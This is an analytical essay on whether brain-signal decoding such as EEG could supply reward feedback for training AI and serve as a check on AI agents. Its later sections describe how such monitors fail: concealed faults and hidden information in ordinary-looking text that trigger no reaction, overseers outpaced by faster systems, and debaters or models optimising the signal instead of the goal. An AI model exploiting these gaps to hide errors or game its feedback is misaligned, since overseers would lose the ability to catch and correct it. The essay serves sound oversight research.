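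Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. If X is the mental process and Z is the brain activity, then

odds of X after seeing Z = odds of X before × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. It is large only if the activity is selective, meaning much more common when the process is happening than when it isn't.

Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language processing, a link that is among the best known in neuroscience. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube in that area. It was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). The ratio of these rates, called the Bayes factor, was about 2.3, which statisticians conventionally regard as weak evidence. Seeing activity there should raise a person's estimate that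 a task involved language from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to only about 20%.

Smaller regions were more selective, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. This is discouraging for scalp EEG, which has coarse spatial resolution.

The best reply is that a calibrated decoder doesn't rely on what earlier studies concluded about a brain region, because researchers can measure directly how often the decoder is right about known examples. *Beyond mind-reading* (2006) describes how researchers began applying pattern-classification algorithms to fMRI activity across many points in the brain, to decode what the brain was representing at a particular time. Such a decoder can combine many weak clues into a more selective one.

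However, this shows only that the decoder can distinguish between the states in its calibration data. Suppose a patient reads 100 answers. He disapproves of 10, finds 30 upsetting but wants them anyway, and is untroubled by 60. A decoder calibrated on only the first and third kinds flags 80% of the answers he disapproves of and 20% of those that don't trouble him. If upsetting news produces much the same signal as disapproval, the decoder will flag 8 answers he disapproves of, 24 upsetting ones and 12 that don't trouble him. Only 8 of its 44 flags, or 18%, would then mark answers he disapproves of.

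The developer could add upsetting but welcome answers to the calibration set as a separate class. That would help if the two kinds of reaction differ enough in scalp recordings, but the failure to decode moral agreement from EEG is a reason to doubt that they do. The text of the answer could also help. Poldrack recommends choosing tasks in which the process of interest is already likely, because a high prior probability makes up for weak brain evidence. A language model can identify a cancer diagnosis in the answer and infer that a negative reaction probably doesn't indicate a defect, though much of the evidence then comes from the text rather than the brain.

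Poldrack also points out that inferences from behaviour have the same limitation. The patient's rating of three out of five could reflect the tone of the answer, his mood or a careless click, so ratings are a less secure standard for judging brain signals than they might seem.

### Whether there is a value to read

Donoso's equation adds a neural score to a reward, as though the brain assigned each answer a number. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain usually does this. They define economic value as a quantity on a common scale, where a person could place an orange, an hour of free time or a car. An item's value must not depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain can work out such values when it needs to, but think it makes most choices in other ways.

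People often use shortcuts to make choices. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are about the same. Such rules can lead a person to prefer flat A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of values for the flats could produce these choices, because A would have to be worth more than itself.

A brain that chooses by a shortcut, without calculating value, can still produce activity that correlates with value. Hayden and Niv compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a place for a hive. About twenty features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very well. Scouts that like a site recruit others, and the swarm chooses the site that gains supporters fastest. An observer would find that better sites had more supporters, even though no bee had worked out what any site was worth.

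Their strongest evidence against Donoso comes from recordings of single neurons. In the experiment that first identified value-related neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was the better option A, and strongly when it was the worse option C. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the signal is the difference in value between an option and its alternative. B then scores −1 when paired with A and +1 when paired with C. If a developer adds these scores to a reward, the same answer counts as bad or good depending on what the annotator read alongside it.

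This would not affect comparisons within a pair, since the better answer gets the higher score either way. It might distort comparisons between pairs, where even people's choices can go wrong. Hayden and Niv describe a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When then offered the worse of the rewarding options or the better of the punishing ones, people tended to choose the punishing option, apparently because it had been the better one in its pair. Similarly, an annotator might react more favourably to the best of several bad answers than to the second-best of several good ones.

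Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. In their example, a learner has four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It strengthens whichever actions turn out better than expected, and may end up always choosing the third. Its tendencies to choose the four actions would then be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Anyone who read these as values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless, although it brings as much juice as the third.

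This view faces serious opposition. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* describes cells that encode the subjective value of the goods on offer, taking several of their qualities into account. The cells' activity also varies with the choices made. The title makes the stronger claim that the relationship is causal, and if the encoded values help cause the choice, they are more than a by-product. Other defenders of value coding argue that these neurons compute values even when there is nothing to choose, which is what a passive interface would need.

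Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum object in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* (2021) that animals can make simple decisions without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have already experienced the values. Hayden and Niv propose a test that might settle part of the argument. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two pictures that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce about the same response as one picture that signals 0.2. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried it.

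A passive interface could work without a common scale. It needs only a signal that reliably varies with preference in the situations where people use the interface, and the fMRI research on what people will pay suggests that such signals exist. But without a common scale, success in one area is weaker evidence of success in another, so if a decoder worked for pictures of ice cubes, researchers would still have to test it on medical advice.

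Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Hayden and Niv draw on the work of the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who proposed that people construct their preferences when they make a decision. This would explain why people give conflicting answers when asked in different ways what something is worth. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, the patient may have had no view on blunt and gentle answers when he winced. The recording would contain some of what he later used to form a view, and a different question could have led him to a different one.

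### Learning from answers that may be wrong

Someone, usually the person wearing the cap, has to label which of the reactions used to train a decoder are favourable. If people can't reliably report what they want, a decoder fitted to their reports may be unreliable too, which would defeat its purpose. Its reliability depends on the kind of mistakes people make in those reports.

Random mistakes are the easy case. Suppose an annotator knows what she wants but presses the wrong button 20% of the time because she is tired. With enough examples, her slips will mostly cancel out, and the decoder could be right more often than a single button press. The developer might not notice, though, because the only labels available for testing the decoder contain the same slips. If the decoder is right with probability q, the labels are wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent,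 the decoder will agree with the labels

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

of the time. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.2, that is 74%. The decoder appears to be worse than the button presses, which are right 80% of the time, when it is actually better.

Consistent labeling errors don't average out. If an annotator marks down every frightening answer, even the useful ones, the decoder will learn to treat fear as a sign of disapproval. It may agree with her ratings 95% of the time, but those ratings contain the error, and more data from her will make the decoder reproduce it more accurately.

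Ordinary RLHF has a related problem. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that developers always assume some model of how people produce their preferences, even if they don't state it, and that developers who assume a poor model risk learning a poor approximation of what people want. The researchers tested whether they could instead influence people to express preferences the way the model assumes. Adding brain signals requires a second assumption, about how preferences produce reactions, and it's harder to imagine instructing people to react differently.

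A decoder could also be useful where nobody has asked the person for a rating, as in Zander's plan to attach a reaction to each sentence. After calibration on a few hundred explicit judgments, it could fill in ratings that would be tedious to ask for. But a reward model trained only on text can also estimate how a person would judge each sentence, so the brain recording is valuable only if it improves on that estimate.

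The existing experiments can't show whether a decoded reaction reveals what a person wants, partly because the chatbot and image studies discarded trials with unexpected or inconsistent answers. This made the labels more reliable but also removed many of the cases in which people hesitated, changed their minds or held an unexpected view. In those cases, a recording might reveal something that a single answer doesn't.

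A better test would compare the decoded reaction with what people think after reflection, rather than with their immediate answer. Researchers could calibrate a decoder on easy cases, then have people read and rate difficult ones while wearing an EEG cap. A week later, the same people would learn more about each case, see the arguments on both sides and judge it again. If the EEG helped to predict which ratings they would revise, and in which direction, it would contain evidence about their reflective preferences that the first rating lacked. If it predicted only the first rating, it would add no information to that rating.

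### Separating preferences from irrationality

An AI system might avoid people's unreliable reports by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, a form of value learning, infers a person's goals from behaviour alone and expresses them as a reward function. People make systematic mistakes, but the usual methods assume that they pursue their goals perfectly or with only random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is.

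They call a complete description of what someone would do in every situation a policy, π. They divide it into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The two parts have to reproduce the behaviour:

p(R) = π

Suppose the patient always chooses the full explanation in the morning and a reassuring summary at midnight. Many combinations of reward and planner fit this behaviour, and they have very different implications for an assistant that tries to give him what he wants:

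| What the patient wants (R) | How he turns wants into actions (p) | Best answer in the morning, at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| The full explanation, at any hour | Picks what he wants, except that fear takes over at midnight | Full, full |
| The full explanation in the morning and reassurance at midnight | Always picks what he wants | Full, reassuring |
| The opposite of whatever he chooses | Always picks what he least wants | Reassuring, full |
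| Nothing in particular | Behaves this way whatever he wants | Either, either |
| To avoid the full explanation at any hour | Picks what he least wants, except that fear takes over at midnight | Reassuring, reassuring |

More observation won't help, because all five rows predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof is that for any policy, some planner produces it whatever the reward, as in the fourth row. Using an earlier result, they add that whatever an AI system does without information about the reward, its shortfall under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst shortfall any system could produce.

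When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. By this measure, the absurd explanations are very simple. A program for the second, third or fourth row needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. The last row reverses the signs in the first, so its program is about as long as the first row's. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't even settle whether the patient wants the truth or hates it.

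A realistic explanation would probably be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for the same goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planner would have to include that difference. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by examples, while the result about the absurd explanations has been proved for any programming language in which certain basic operations are short.

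To choose between the rows, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't provide them. People make such assumptions about each other constantly, and often agree. Most people would reject the third row at once because they already have a view of what human beings are like.

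Brain data reveals more than behaviour does about the process behind a patient's choices, but the same theorem applies if the recording is treated as one more thing he produces. The policy then consists of his choices and his brain activity, and a planner that produces both regardless of the reward still fits perfectly. Recordings help only if the observer assumes that some of the activity reflects what he wants and some of it reflects interference.

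Suppose an EEG recording shows a strong fear response at midnight, just before the patient chooses reassurance. This fits the first row, in which fear overrides his wish to know, but it fits the second equally well if he values a calm night and the fear reminds him of that. The observer still has to decide whether the fear is part of the planner or the reward.

Brain data therefore replaces one assumption about how to infer what people want with another, which can still be an improvement. "People are roughly rational" is sweeping and often false. "Choices made during a strong fear response are less reliable evidence of what someone wants" is narrower, and researchers could test it by checking whether people regret such choices more often. That test assumes that regret is a guide to what people want, but many people would accept that. The patient could also just tell his assistant which row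 is right, and that would probably be more useful than the recording.

### Several scales, and preferences about preferences

Another way to handle the wince is to replace the single number with many scales, as in the proposal for richer approval signals. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, suggested scales such as approval, cringe and humour. He suspected that these might be hard to get from brain recordings, because some of the relevant structures lie deep in the brain, and he wondered whether sweat on the skin or tiny facial movements would be easier to use. He had no opinion on whether the extra scales would help with alignment.

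Separate scores for distress, trust and relevance would at least distinguish a patient's distress at an answer from his trust in it. But a training method usually needs a single number, so somebody has to decide how to weight the scores. Suppose his reaction scores 9 for distress, 8 for trust and 9 for relevance. If distress has a weight of −1 and the others 0.3 each, the total is −3.9, and training will discourage the answer. With weights of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 6.7, and training will encourage it. The patient's reaction is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from somebody's judgment about how much each part of it should count.

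People also have preferences about their preferences, called meta-preferences. The patient, for example, may not want his fear to decide what he is told. Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, argued in the same discussion that work on meta-preferences is crucial to any use of brain data. He worried that more data could make some AI designs worse. A system that explained people in enough physical detail might stop describing them in psychological terms, or might strip away self-deceptions they would rather keep. He wanted methods with a principled reason to expect that more data would improve the results, and thought brain recordings might be a good test of whether a system can find a psychological description in physical measurements.

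*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes one possible method, from a later agenda by Armstrong. The system would collect a person's many partial preferences, each tied to the context in which the person expressed it, and sort them by level. It would then combine them from the top down, letting each level change the procedure for the next. The patient's wish not to be ruled by fear would come first and reduce the weight of his wince. This works only if that wish is among the preferences collected. Nobody has decoded such a meta-preference from EEG, and asking the patient seems much easier.

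Asking people what they want doesn't produce a fixed answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Philosophers have proposed procedures for reaching a stable view, such as reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their principles and judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Armstrong and Mindermann consider all the proposals so far underdefined and disputed. A developer who wants to train on reflective preferences must therefore decide how much people should learn before they answer, who will teach them, and how long they have to think.

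### Whose reactions count

Some patients who use a chatbot would prefer the vaguer answer. If 60% want the full truth and 40% don't, a model trained on the average reaction may learn to give mildly evasive answers that suit neither group. It would be better to let each patient choose, or to learn each user's preference separately, though the second option would take far more calibration.

Combining different people's reactions also requires a common unit. Suppose two readers have reactions of +2 to an answer and a third has a reaction of −6. The total is −2, so the answer counts as bad. But the third reader's scores may always be three times as large because her skull is thinner or her cap fits better. If the developer divides each score by the largest that person usually produces, the reactions become +1, +1 and −1, and the answer counts as good. This is a mistake if the third reader really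 cares more. EEG can't distinguish the two cases because it has no unit for how much something matters. Voting avoids the problem by counting everyone equally, but it ignores how strongly people feel.

Donoso acknowledges that brain data is noisy, highly individual and subject to biases of its own, but he hopes it will also reveal universal features of human thought. He thinks automatic responses have a degree of objectivity that deliberate answers lack. That may be true when someone is trying to flatter the experimenter, but it is much less reassuring when the automatic response is prejudiced.

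An annotator might believe that a doctor's ethnicity has no bearing on the quality of medical advice, but briefly feel distrust when an answer quotes a doctor with a foreign-sounding name. When she rates the answer, she can notice the distrust and set it aside. A decoder would detect it before she could do so. Donoso calls brain data "unfiltered", but the filter in this case is the annotator's considered judgment, and removing it makes the feedback worse.

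Recruiting more annotators wouldn't solve this if they share the prejudice. Suppose each person's reaction to the name combines a shared bias of −0.5 with random variation that has a standard deviation of 2. In one person, the bias is barely detectable. In the average of 100 people, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 while the bias stays at −0.5. Averaging helped the fMRI forecasts because it preserved what participants had in common, and it would also preserve a shared prejudice.

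Ratings contain prejudice too, often without the annotator knowing, and recordings might help to expose it. A developer could show people answers that differ only in the doctor's name, measure the difference in their reactions and subtract it from later scores. This would work for biases that somebody has thought to look for, but it also requires agreement on what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Even within one country, an annotator who recoils from a recipe for roasted crickets might regard her disgust as a prejudice to overcome or as a good reason not to eat crickets, and the developer would have to ask her which it was.

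## Using brain reactions to check AI behaviour

A check on AI behaviour could work even if brain reactions show only salience, because an overseer can act on a reaction without knowing whether it reflects her values. The fourth premise is that reactions help where an AI system's behaviour is hard to judge. This is true only if they reveal problems that the overseer would otherwise miss or notice too late.

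### From a reaction to a pause

Suppose an AI agent is paying a company's overdue invoices while a bookkeeper in an EEG cap watches. A reaction-based check could work like this:

1. The agent displays its next action, such as a payment of £4,200 to a supplier, before carrying it out.
2. The decoder analyses the bookkeeper's brain activity over the next second and estimates the probability that she has perceived an error.
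3. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent pauses and asks her to confirm the payment. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The agent has to wait because the person can react only after seeing the display. According to Poole and Lee, an error-related potential dips 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and rises after 200 to 500. Few people could press a stop button that quickly, but software can make a payment even faster. Waiting one second before each of 1,000 actions would add about 17 minutes to the job. If the agent didn't wait, the bookkeeper might have to try to recover the money.

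The check also saves the bookkeeper from having to report a doubt or decide whether it is worth an interruption, but she still has to watch. The same decoder might work for several kinds of task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) argues that the brain's error-processing system is general, because sights, sounds and touch can all produce error-related potentials. If so, a decoder calibrated on misdirected payments might also detect a reaction to a wrongly addressed email.

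But if the bookkeeper consciously notices every error that her brain registers, the cap's only advantage over a stop button is that it is slightly faster. The cap would be much more valuable if her brain also reacted to errors she overlooked.

### Fake faces

The best-known evidence for such reactions concerns computer-generated faces. Medical Xpress, in *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you are* (2022), reported that people's brains had detected fakes better than their eyes. The experiment behind the headline comes from Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Are you for real?*

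Researchers showed 22 students rapid sequences of images that included real faces, realistic fakes and cruder fakes. The students watched for a dot to change colour and learned only afterwards that some of the images were fake. In a separate online experiment, 100 people saw 25 real and 25 fake faces for a fifth of a second each and judged which were real. Half of them saw the realistic fakes and half saw the cruder ones. The table shows the results for upright faces, with the EEG figures taken from sequences of five images a second.

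| | Cruder fakes and real faces | Realistic fakes and real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy of the EEG decoder | 53% | 52% |
| Fakes that viewers called fake | 68% | 63% |
| Real faces that viewers called fake | 49% | 69% |
| Viewers' overall accuracy | 60% | 47% |

For cruder fakes, the viewers' answers were clearly more accurate than the decoder's. For realistic fakes, the decoder was 52% accurate and the viewers 47%, but the viewers' answers contained about as much information as the EEG. Viewers scored below 50% because they labelled real faces as fake more often than they did fake ones, so reversing every answer would have given 53% accuracy. A developer would need some labelled faces to discover that the answers should be reversed, but calibrating the decoder also required them.

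The decoder probably did detect a difference in brain activity. Moshel and colleagues tested it on faces it hadn't been trained on. When they turned the realistic fakes upside down, which disrupts normal face perception, accuracy fell to chance. However, such a difference doesn't mean the brain has identified a fake. If the fakes have smoother skin, for example, the visual system will respond to it whether or not anything seems wrong. For cruder fakes, the decoder tended to do well on the same faces as the online viewers. Moshel and colleagues found no such relationship for the realistic fakes, so there is little sign that the brain uses this difference to judge them.

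A newer study has the same difficulty. Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, analysed the EEG of 26 people who looked at 220 real and 220 AI-generated faces while watching for faces with a blue tint. A separate group of 25 people, asked to spot the AI-generated faces, identified only 33% of them on average. Yet between 250 and 350 milliseconds after a face appeared, the EEG group's average voltage towards the back of the head was 5.55 microvolts for AI-generated faces and 4.91 for real ones.

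Another group had rated the AI-generated faces as more attractive (3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.31) and more familiar. Proverbio and Dosaikina think the brain responses reflect these qualities, so a detector based on those responses might flag attractive people. The voltage difference is also far too small to classify one face reliably. If background activity had a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, a decoder using this voltage alone would be right about 51% of the time.

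### Rapid image search

EEG has been more useful for finding objects in long series of images. An analyst typically views two to ten images a second, looking for a particular kind of target, such as an aircraft in an aerial photograph. A target produces a P300 response in the analyst's EEG, and a computer marks the image for a closer look. *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search* (Gerson, Parra and Sajda, 2006) describes a system that did this in real time and reordered the images according to the viewer's responses. *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* cites several studies in which such systems helped analysts find targets faster and more accurately than a standard search.

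Sajda, Gerson and Parra compared an EEG decoder with people's deliberate responses. Each sequence contained 100 images and had a 50% chance of including a single target. Participants released a button when they saw a target. In many cases, the decoder identified targets more accurately than the button releases did.

This is better evidence for a practical check than the face studies, because the decoder worked on single images and people were trying to find the target. But it doesn't show that the decoder found targets that people had failed to notice. At ten images a second, several more images appear before someone can release a button, so it is hard to tell which image they meant. EEG's advantage may therefore be mostly better timing, and much of that advantage would disappear if an agent waited for its overseer to respond. Some of the useful brain activity also came from movement areas,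 which suggests the decoder was partly detecting the button response itself.

Image analysts also know what they are looking for. An overseer can look for a known kind of mistake, such as a payment to the wrong account, but many AI failures will be of a kind nobody has described in advance.

### Errors that readers overlook

*The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness* (Batterink and Neville, 2013) provides the clearest evidence that the brain can react to an error the person does not report. Participants read sentences one word at a time, some with words in the wrong order, such as "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby." They also heard a tone during each sentence and had to identify its pitch as quickly as possible. They noticed 89% of the errors when the tone came well after the error, but only 51% when it came a fifth of a second before the error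 and distracted them.

In the 24 people whose data the researchers analysed, the overlooked errors still produced a negative voltage over the front of the head within 400 milliseconds. Noticed errors produced a similar early response, followed by a later positive one that did not appear when people missed the error. Overlooked errors also slowed the median response to the tone from 678 to 712 milliseconds, which makes it harder to dismiss the EEG result as an accident of the recording.

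These results call for some caution. Participants judged each sentence only after it ended, so they may have briefly noticed an error and then forgotten it. The word before the error also differed from the corresponding word in the correct sentences, and small voltage differences appeared before the error could have caused them. The result for overlooked errors is an average over about 30 sentences per person, whereas a live check would have to detect the response to a single sentence.

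Errors of meaning seem to behave differently. Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, used questions such as "After an air crash, where should the survivors be buried?" Many people miss the problem because "survivors" fits the topic so well. When participants missed errors like this, their EEG showed no evidence that they had detected them unconsciously. An eye-tracking study, *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (2008), found that such errors disrupted reading only when people reported them. A University of Glasgow thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, found some signs of unconscious processing but describes them as weak and in need of replication.

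Fluent readers apply the rules of word order automatically, so their brains may react to a violation even when their attention is elsewhere. To notice that survivors shouldn't be buried, they have to think about what "survivors" means. The AI mistakes that overseers most need help with are closer to this second kind of error. A chatbot rarely scrambles its word order, but it may recommend a plausible drug that is dangerous for a particular patient.

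According to *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017), when people make mistakes themselves, the early negative part of the error response can occur even if they don't report the mistake, while the later positive part seems to require awareness. A small early response often appears after correct actions too. A decoder that relied on the early part might catch more unreported errors, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

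Even errors that listeners can notice are hard to detect from a single brain response. *Electroencephalogram-Based Single-Trial Detection of Language Expectation Violations in Listening to Speech* reports accuracies of 59.5% for errors in meaning and 57.7% for errors in grammar among 18 people.

### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The decoder has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the harmful actions, and a specificity of 80%, so it correctly ignores 80% of the harmless ones. It will flag 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 198 of the 990 harmless ones. Of its 206 flags, only 8 are right. By Bayes' theorem,

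P(harmful | flag) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.039

A decoder that sounds accurate is therefore wrong about 96% of the time when it raises a flag. A decoder with 60% sensitivity and specificity, close to the accuracies for spoken sentences, would raise 402 flags, of which 6 would be correct.

The decoder is quite useful for deciding which actions to review. If each review takes two minutes, checking the 206 flagged actions takes nearly seven hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. A random sample of 206 actions would include only about two of the harmful ones.

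Brain reactions are less suitable for stopping an agent in the middle of its work. There are about 26 flags for every harmful action caught. If each pause takes two minutes, pausing is worthwhile only if preventing an average harmful action is worth more than about 52 minutes of work. Pausing could easily be justified for bank transfers, but not for typing errors in internal notes. People may also start confirming actions without reading them after the first hundred false alarms.

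### Repeated readings and second checks

Combining several readings could reduce the false alarms, but the same payment is unlikely to surprise the bookkeeper twice. Image-search researchers have found ways to collect several responses. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2017), in *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection*, displayed three images at once and showed each target three times. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* describes systems that combine the EEG of several viewers.

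The table shows what would happen to the 1,000 actions if every reading had 80% sensitivity and specificity and the errors were independent. In the last row, someone investigates each flagged action with a method that has 95% sensitivity and specificity, such as comparing the invoice with delivery records.

| Rule for raising a final flag | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | Harmless actions flagged, of 990 | Flags that are right |
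|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 8.0 | 198 | 4% |
| Both of two readings | 6.4 | 40 | 14% |
| At least two of three readings | 9.0 | 103 | 8% |
| At least three of five readings | 9.4 | 57 | 14% |
| One reading, then an investigation | 7.6 | 10 | 43% |

The investigation helps more than extra viewers, but it can't find harmful actions that the first reading missed. If it were practical to investigate all 1,000 actions, the investigation would find 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones without any EEG.

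Viewers' errors probably won't be independent. Suppose 100 of the 198 false alarms come from harmless actions that surprise everyone, such as a payment in an unusual currency, and that every viewer reacts to the same eight harmful actions while nobody understands the other two. If the remaining false alarms are random, requiring two viewers to flag an action leaves about 111 false alarms, and only 7% of the flags are right. With independent errors, those figures would be 40 and 14%. More viewers with the same training won't reliably reveal the other two harmful actions, but a delivery record might, because its errors have different causes.

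### The limits of the overseer's understanding

The most serious problem is that people react only to what they perceive and understand. *EEG-Features for Generalized Deepfake Detection* (2024), for example, cites earlier work showing that fake videos can be told from genuine ones if the viewer knows at least one of the people in them. Someone who has never seen a company's chief executive speak has less reason to find a fake video of her strange.

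The effect on a reaction-based check can be large. Suppose the bookkeeper would recognise only 3 of the 10 harmful actions as errors. The decoder flags those three 80% of the time, and flags the other seven only at its false-alarm rate of 20%. It therefore catches an average of

3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.8

harmful actions instead of 8. A majority vote among five bookkeepers with the same knowledge would catch 3.2. The extra readings filter out noise, including the lucky false alarms, so the result gets closer to the three errors that the bookkeepers can recognise.

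Long agent tasks make errors harder to recognise because the evidence may be spread over hours. An agent might pay an invoice at nine in the morning and pay for the same delivery again at noon, under a different reference number. Each payment looks normal by itself. A bookkeeper who doesn't remember the first won't be surprised by the second, so there will be no reaction to decode. A summary at noon would help only if it showed the two payments together.

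AI agents may also take too many actions for people to watch. At the pace of the maze experiment, one action every 1.5 seconds, a person could see 2,400 actions an hour. A hundred agents that each took 1,000 actions an hour would need about 42 overseers working without a break. A code edit takes much longer to understand than a move in a maze, and at 15 seconds per action, the same agents would need more than 400 overseers. Tired or busy overseers would probably miss more, since the Glasgow thesis found that how well readers detected errors varied with their mental load and instructions.

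In technical work, surprise can be an unreliable sign of error. A correct but unfamiliar tax calculation may startle an accountant, who may then accept a familiar-looking one that applies last year's rules. As an AI system becomes more capable than its overseer, more of its good decisions will look strange to her, just as a strong chess move often looks like a blunder to a weaker player. The decoder could therefore measure her surprise perfectly and still become a worse guide to whether the system had made a mistake.

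Concealed faults are even harder to detect, because the overseer may see nothing out of place. A report that leaves out an unfavourable test result can read just as smoothly as an honest one. niplav's idea of following an AI system's reasoning in real time could work if any attempt to hide information were visible in a form the person understood. If the hidden information looked like ordinary text, there would be no reason to expect a brain reaction, however good the recording.

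Using brain reactions to check an AI is therefore most promising when the overseer knows enough to judge its behaviour but is likely to be slow, distracted or reluctant to interrupt. For example, an experienced surgeon watching a robot might recognise a bad movement before she could say anything.

### A constant advantage over improving systems

niplav raises an objection that would apply even to an excellent decoder. A person at a keyboard can already do everything that a person with a brain interface can do to supervise an AI system, only more slowly. If an interface makes the overseer twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI system becomes twice as fast or as capable.

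The time gained can be calculated. If the amount of AI work that needs checking doubles every T months, and an interface multiplies what an overseer can check by b, then the interface delays the point at which she falls behind by

T × log₂ b

months. If T is six months, an interface that doubles her output gains her six months, and one that multiplies it by eight gains her 18. This could still be valuable if developers used the time to find better methods. But each further delay of the same length requires another doubling of the overseer's output, and human reading speed sets a limit.

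niplav adds that people become the bottleneck once an AI system exceeds human ability at most of the task. A company that waits for a bookkeeper's reaction to every payment may lose business to one that doesn't. Oversight should also be a second line of defence, on this view, behind an AI system that already tolerates safety measures. Faster supervision can't provide that first line.

The objection is strongest against a scheme in which a person watches every action. Overseers could instead inspect a sample, or only the actions with serious consequences, so human work need not grow as fast as AI work. The objection also depends on the claim that a keyboard could do the same job. If brain activity revealed errors that people couldn't report, the interface would supply information that typing couldn't. The experiment on word order suggests that this is possible, but the findings on errors of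 meaning make it doubtful for the cases that matter most.

### Approval signals in debate

Another reply is to change what the overseer has to judge. In debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers, the judge doesn't have to check all of an agent's work. Suppose one system claims that the agent handled the invoices correctly, and the other replies that invoices 298 and 311 are for the same delivery. The bookkeeper can settle the point by comparing the two documents, even though she would not have found the duplicate herself among 1,000 payments. In approval-based amplification, where a person with AI assistance scores a model's output, an assistant could direct her to the same pair of invoices.

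The debate or assistant that helps the judge can improve along with the systems being examined, so this answers niplav better than a faster interface would. But the judge would get that benefit without any brain recording. To add anything, EEG would have to make the judge's verdict more informative or more accurate.

The simplest approach would be to attach the judge's decoded reaction to each argument. Developers could then see which arguments persuaded her, which a verdict alone doesn't show. For example, they might see that she doubted the third argument but accepted the fourth. But each reaction would add little information if the decoder were only as accurate as the one for false statements in the chatbot study.

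Developers could add these reactions to the score that trains the debaters, but the debaters might then learn to produce favourable reactions without improving their arguments. It would be safer to use the reactions only to prompt the judge. If the bookkeeper was about to accept a case but had shown signs of noticing an error in the third argument, the software would ask her to reread it before deciding, and her verdict would still determine the outcome.

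Researchers could test this with debates whose correct answers they already know. They would prompt one group of judges to reread the argument their EEG had flagged and a second group to reread a randomly chosen argument, while a third group would choose what to reread. All three groups would have the same time. If the first group reached the correct verdict more often than the other two, the recordings would have helped people judge something they found hard. To learn whether the benefit lasts as AI systems improve, the researchers would have to repeat the test with stronger debaters and harder questions.

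## What happens when an AI system optimises for the signal

The fifth premise is that decoded reactions still track what people want when an AI system optimises for them. A reaction might track this in a laboratory test, then stop once a system searches for outputs that raise it. Ratings lose some of their validity when systems optimise for them. Whether brain signals would lose less validity has mostly been argued about so far, with little testing.

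### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen. If a coach picks basketball players by height alone, the tallest candidates will tend to be worse players than their height suggests, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. Optimisation can also push a system towards unusual outputs for which the correlation between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

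Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest decoded score. Assume that the score and the answer's true value to the reader are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the average answer. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5, so the chosen answer's true value averages about 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If the chatbot could choose by true value instead, the average would be about 2.5.

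This is disappointing but harmless, because a longer search still helps. The best of 1,000 answers would be worth about 1.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normal with an average of zero, then

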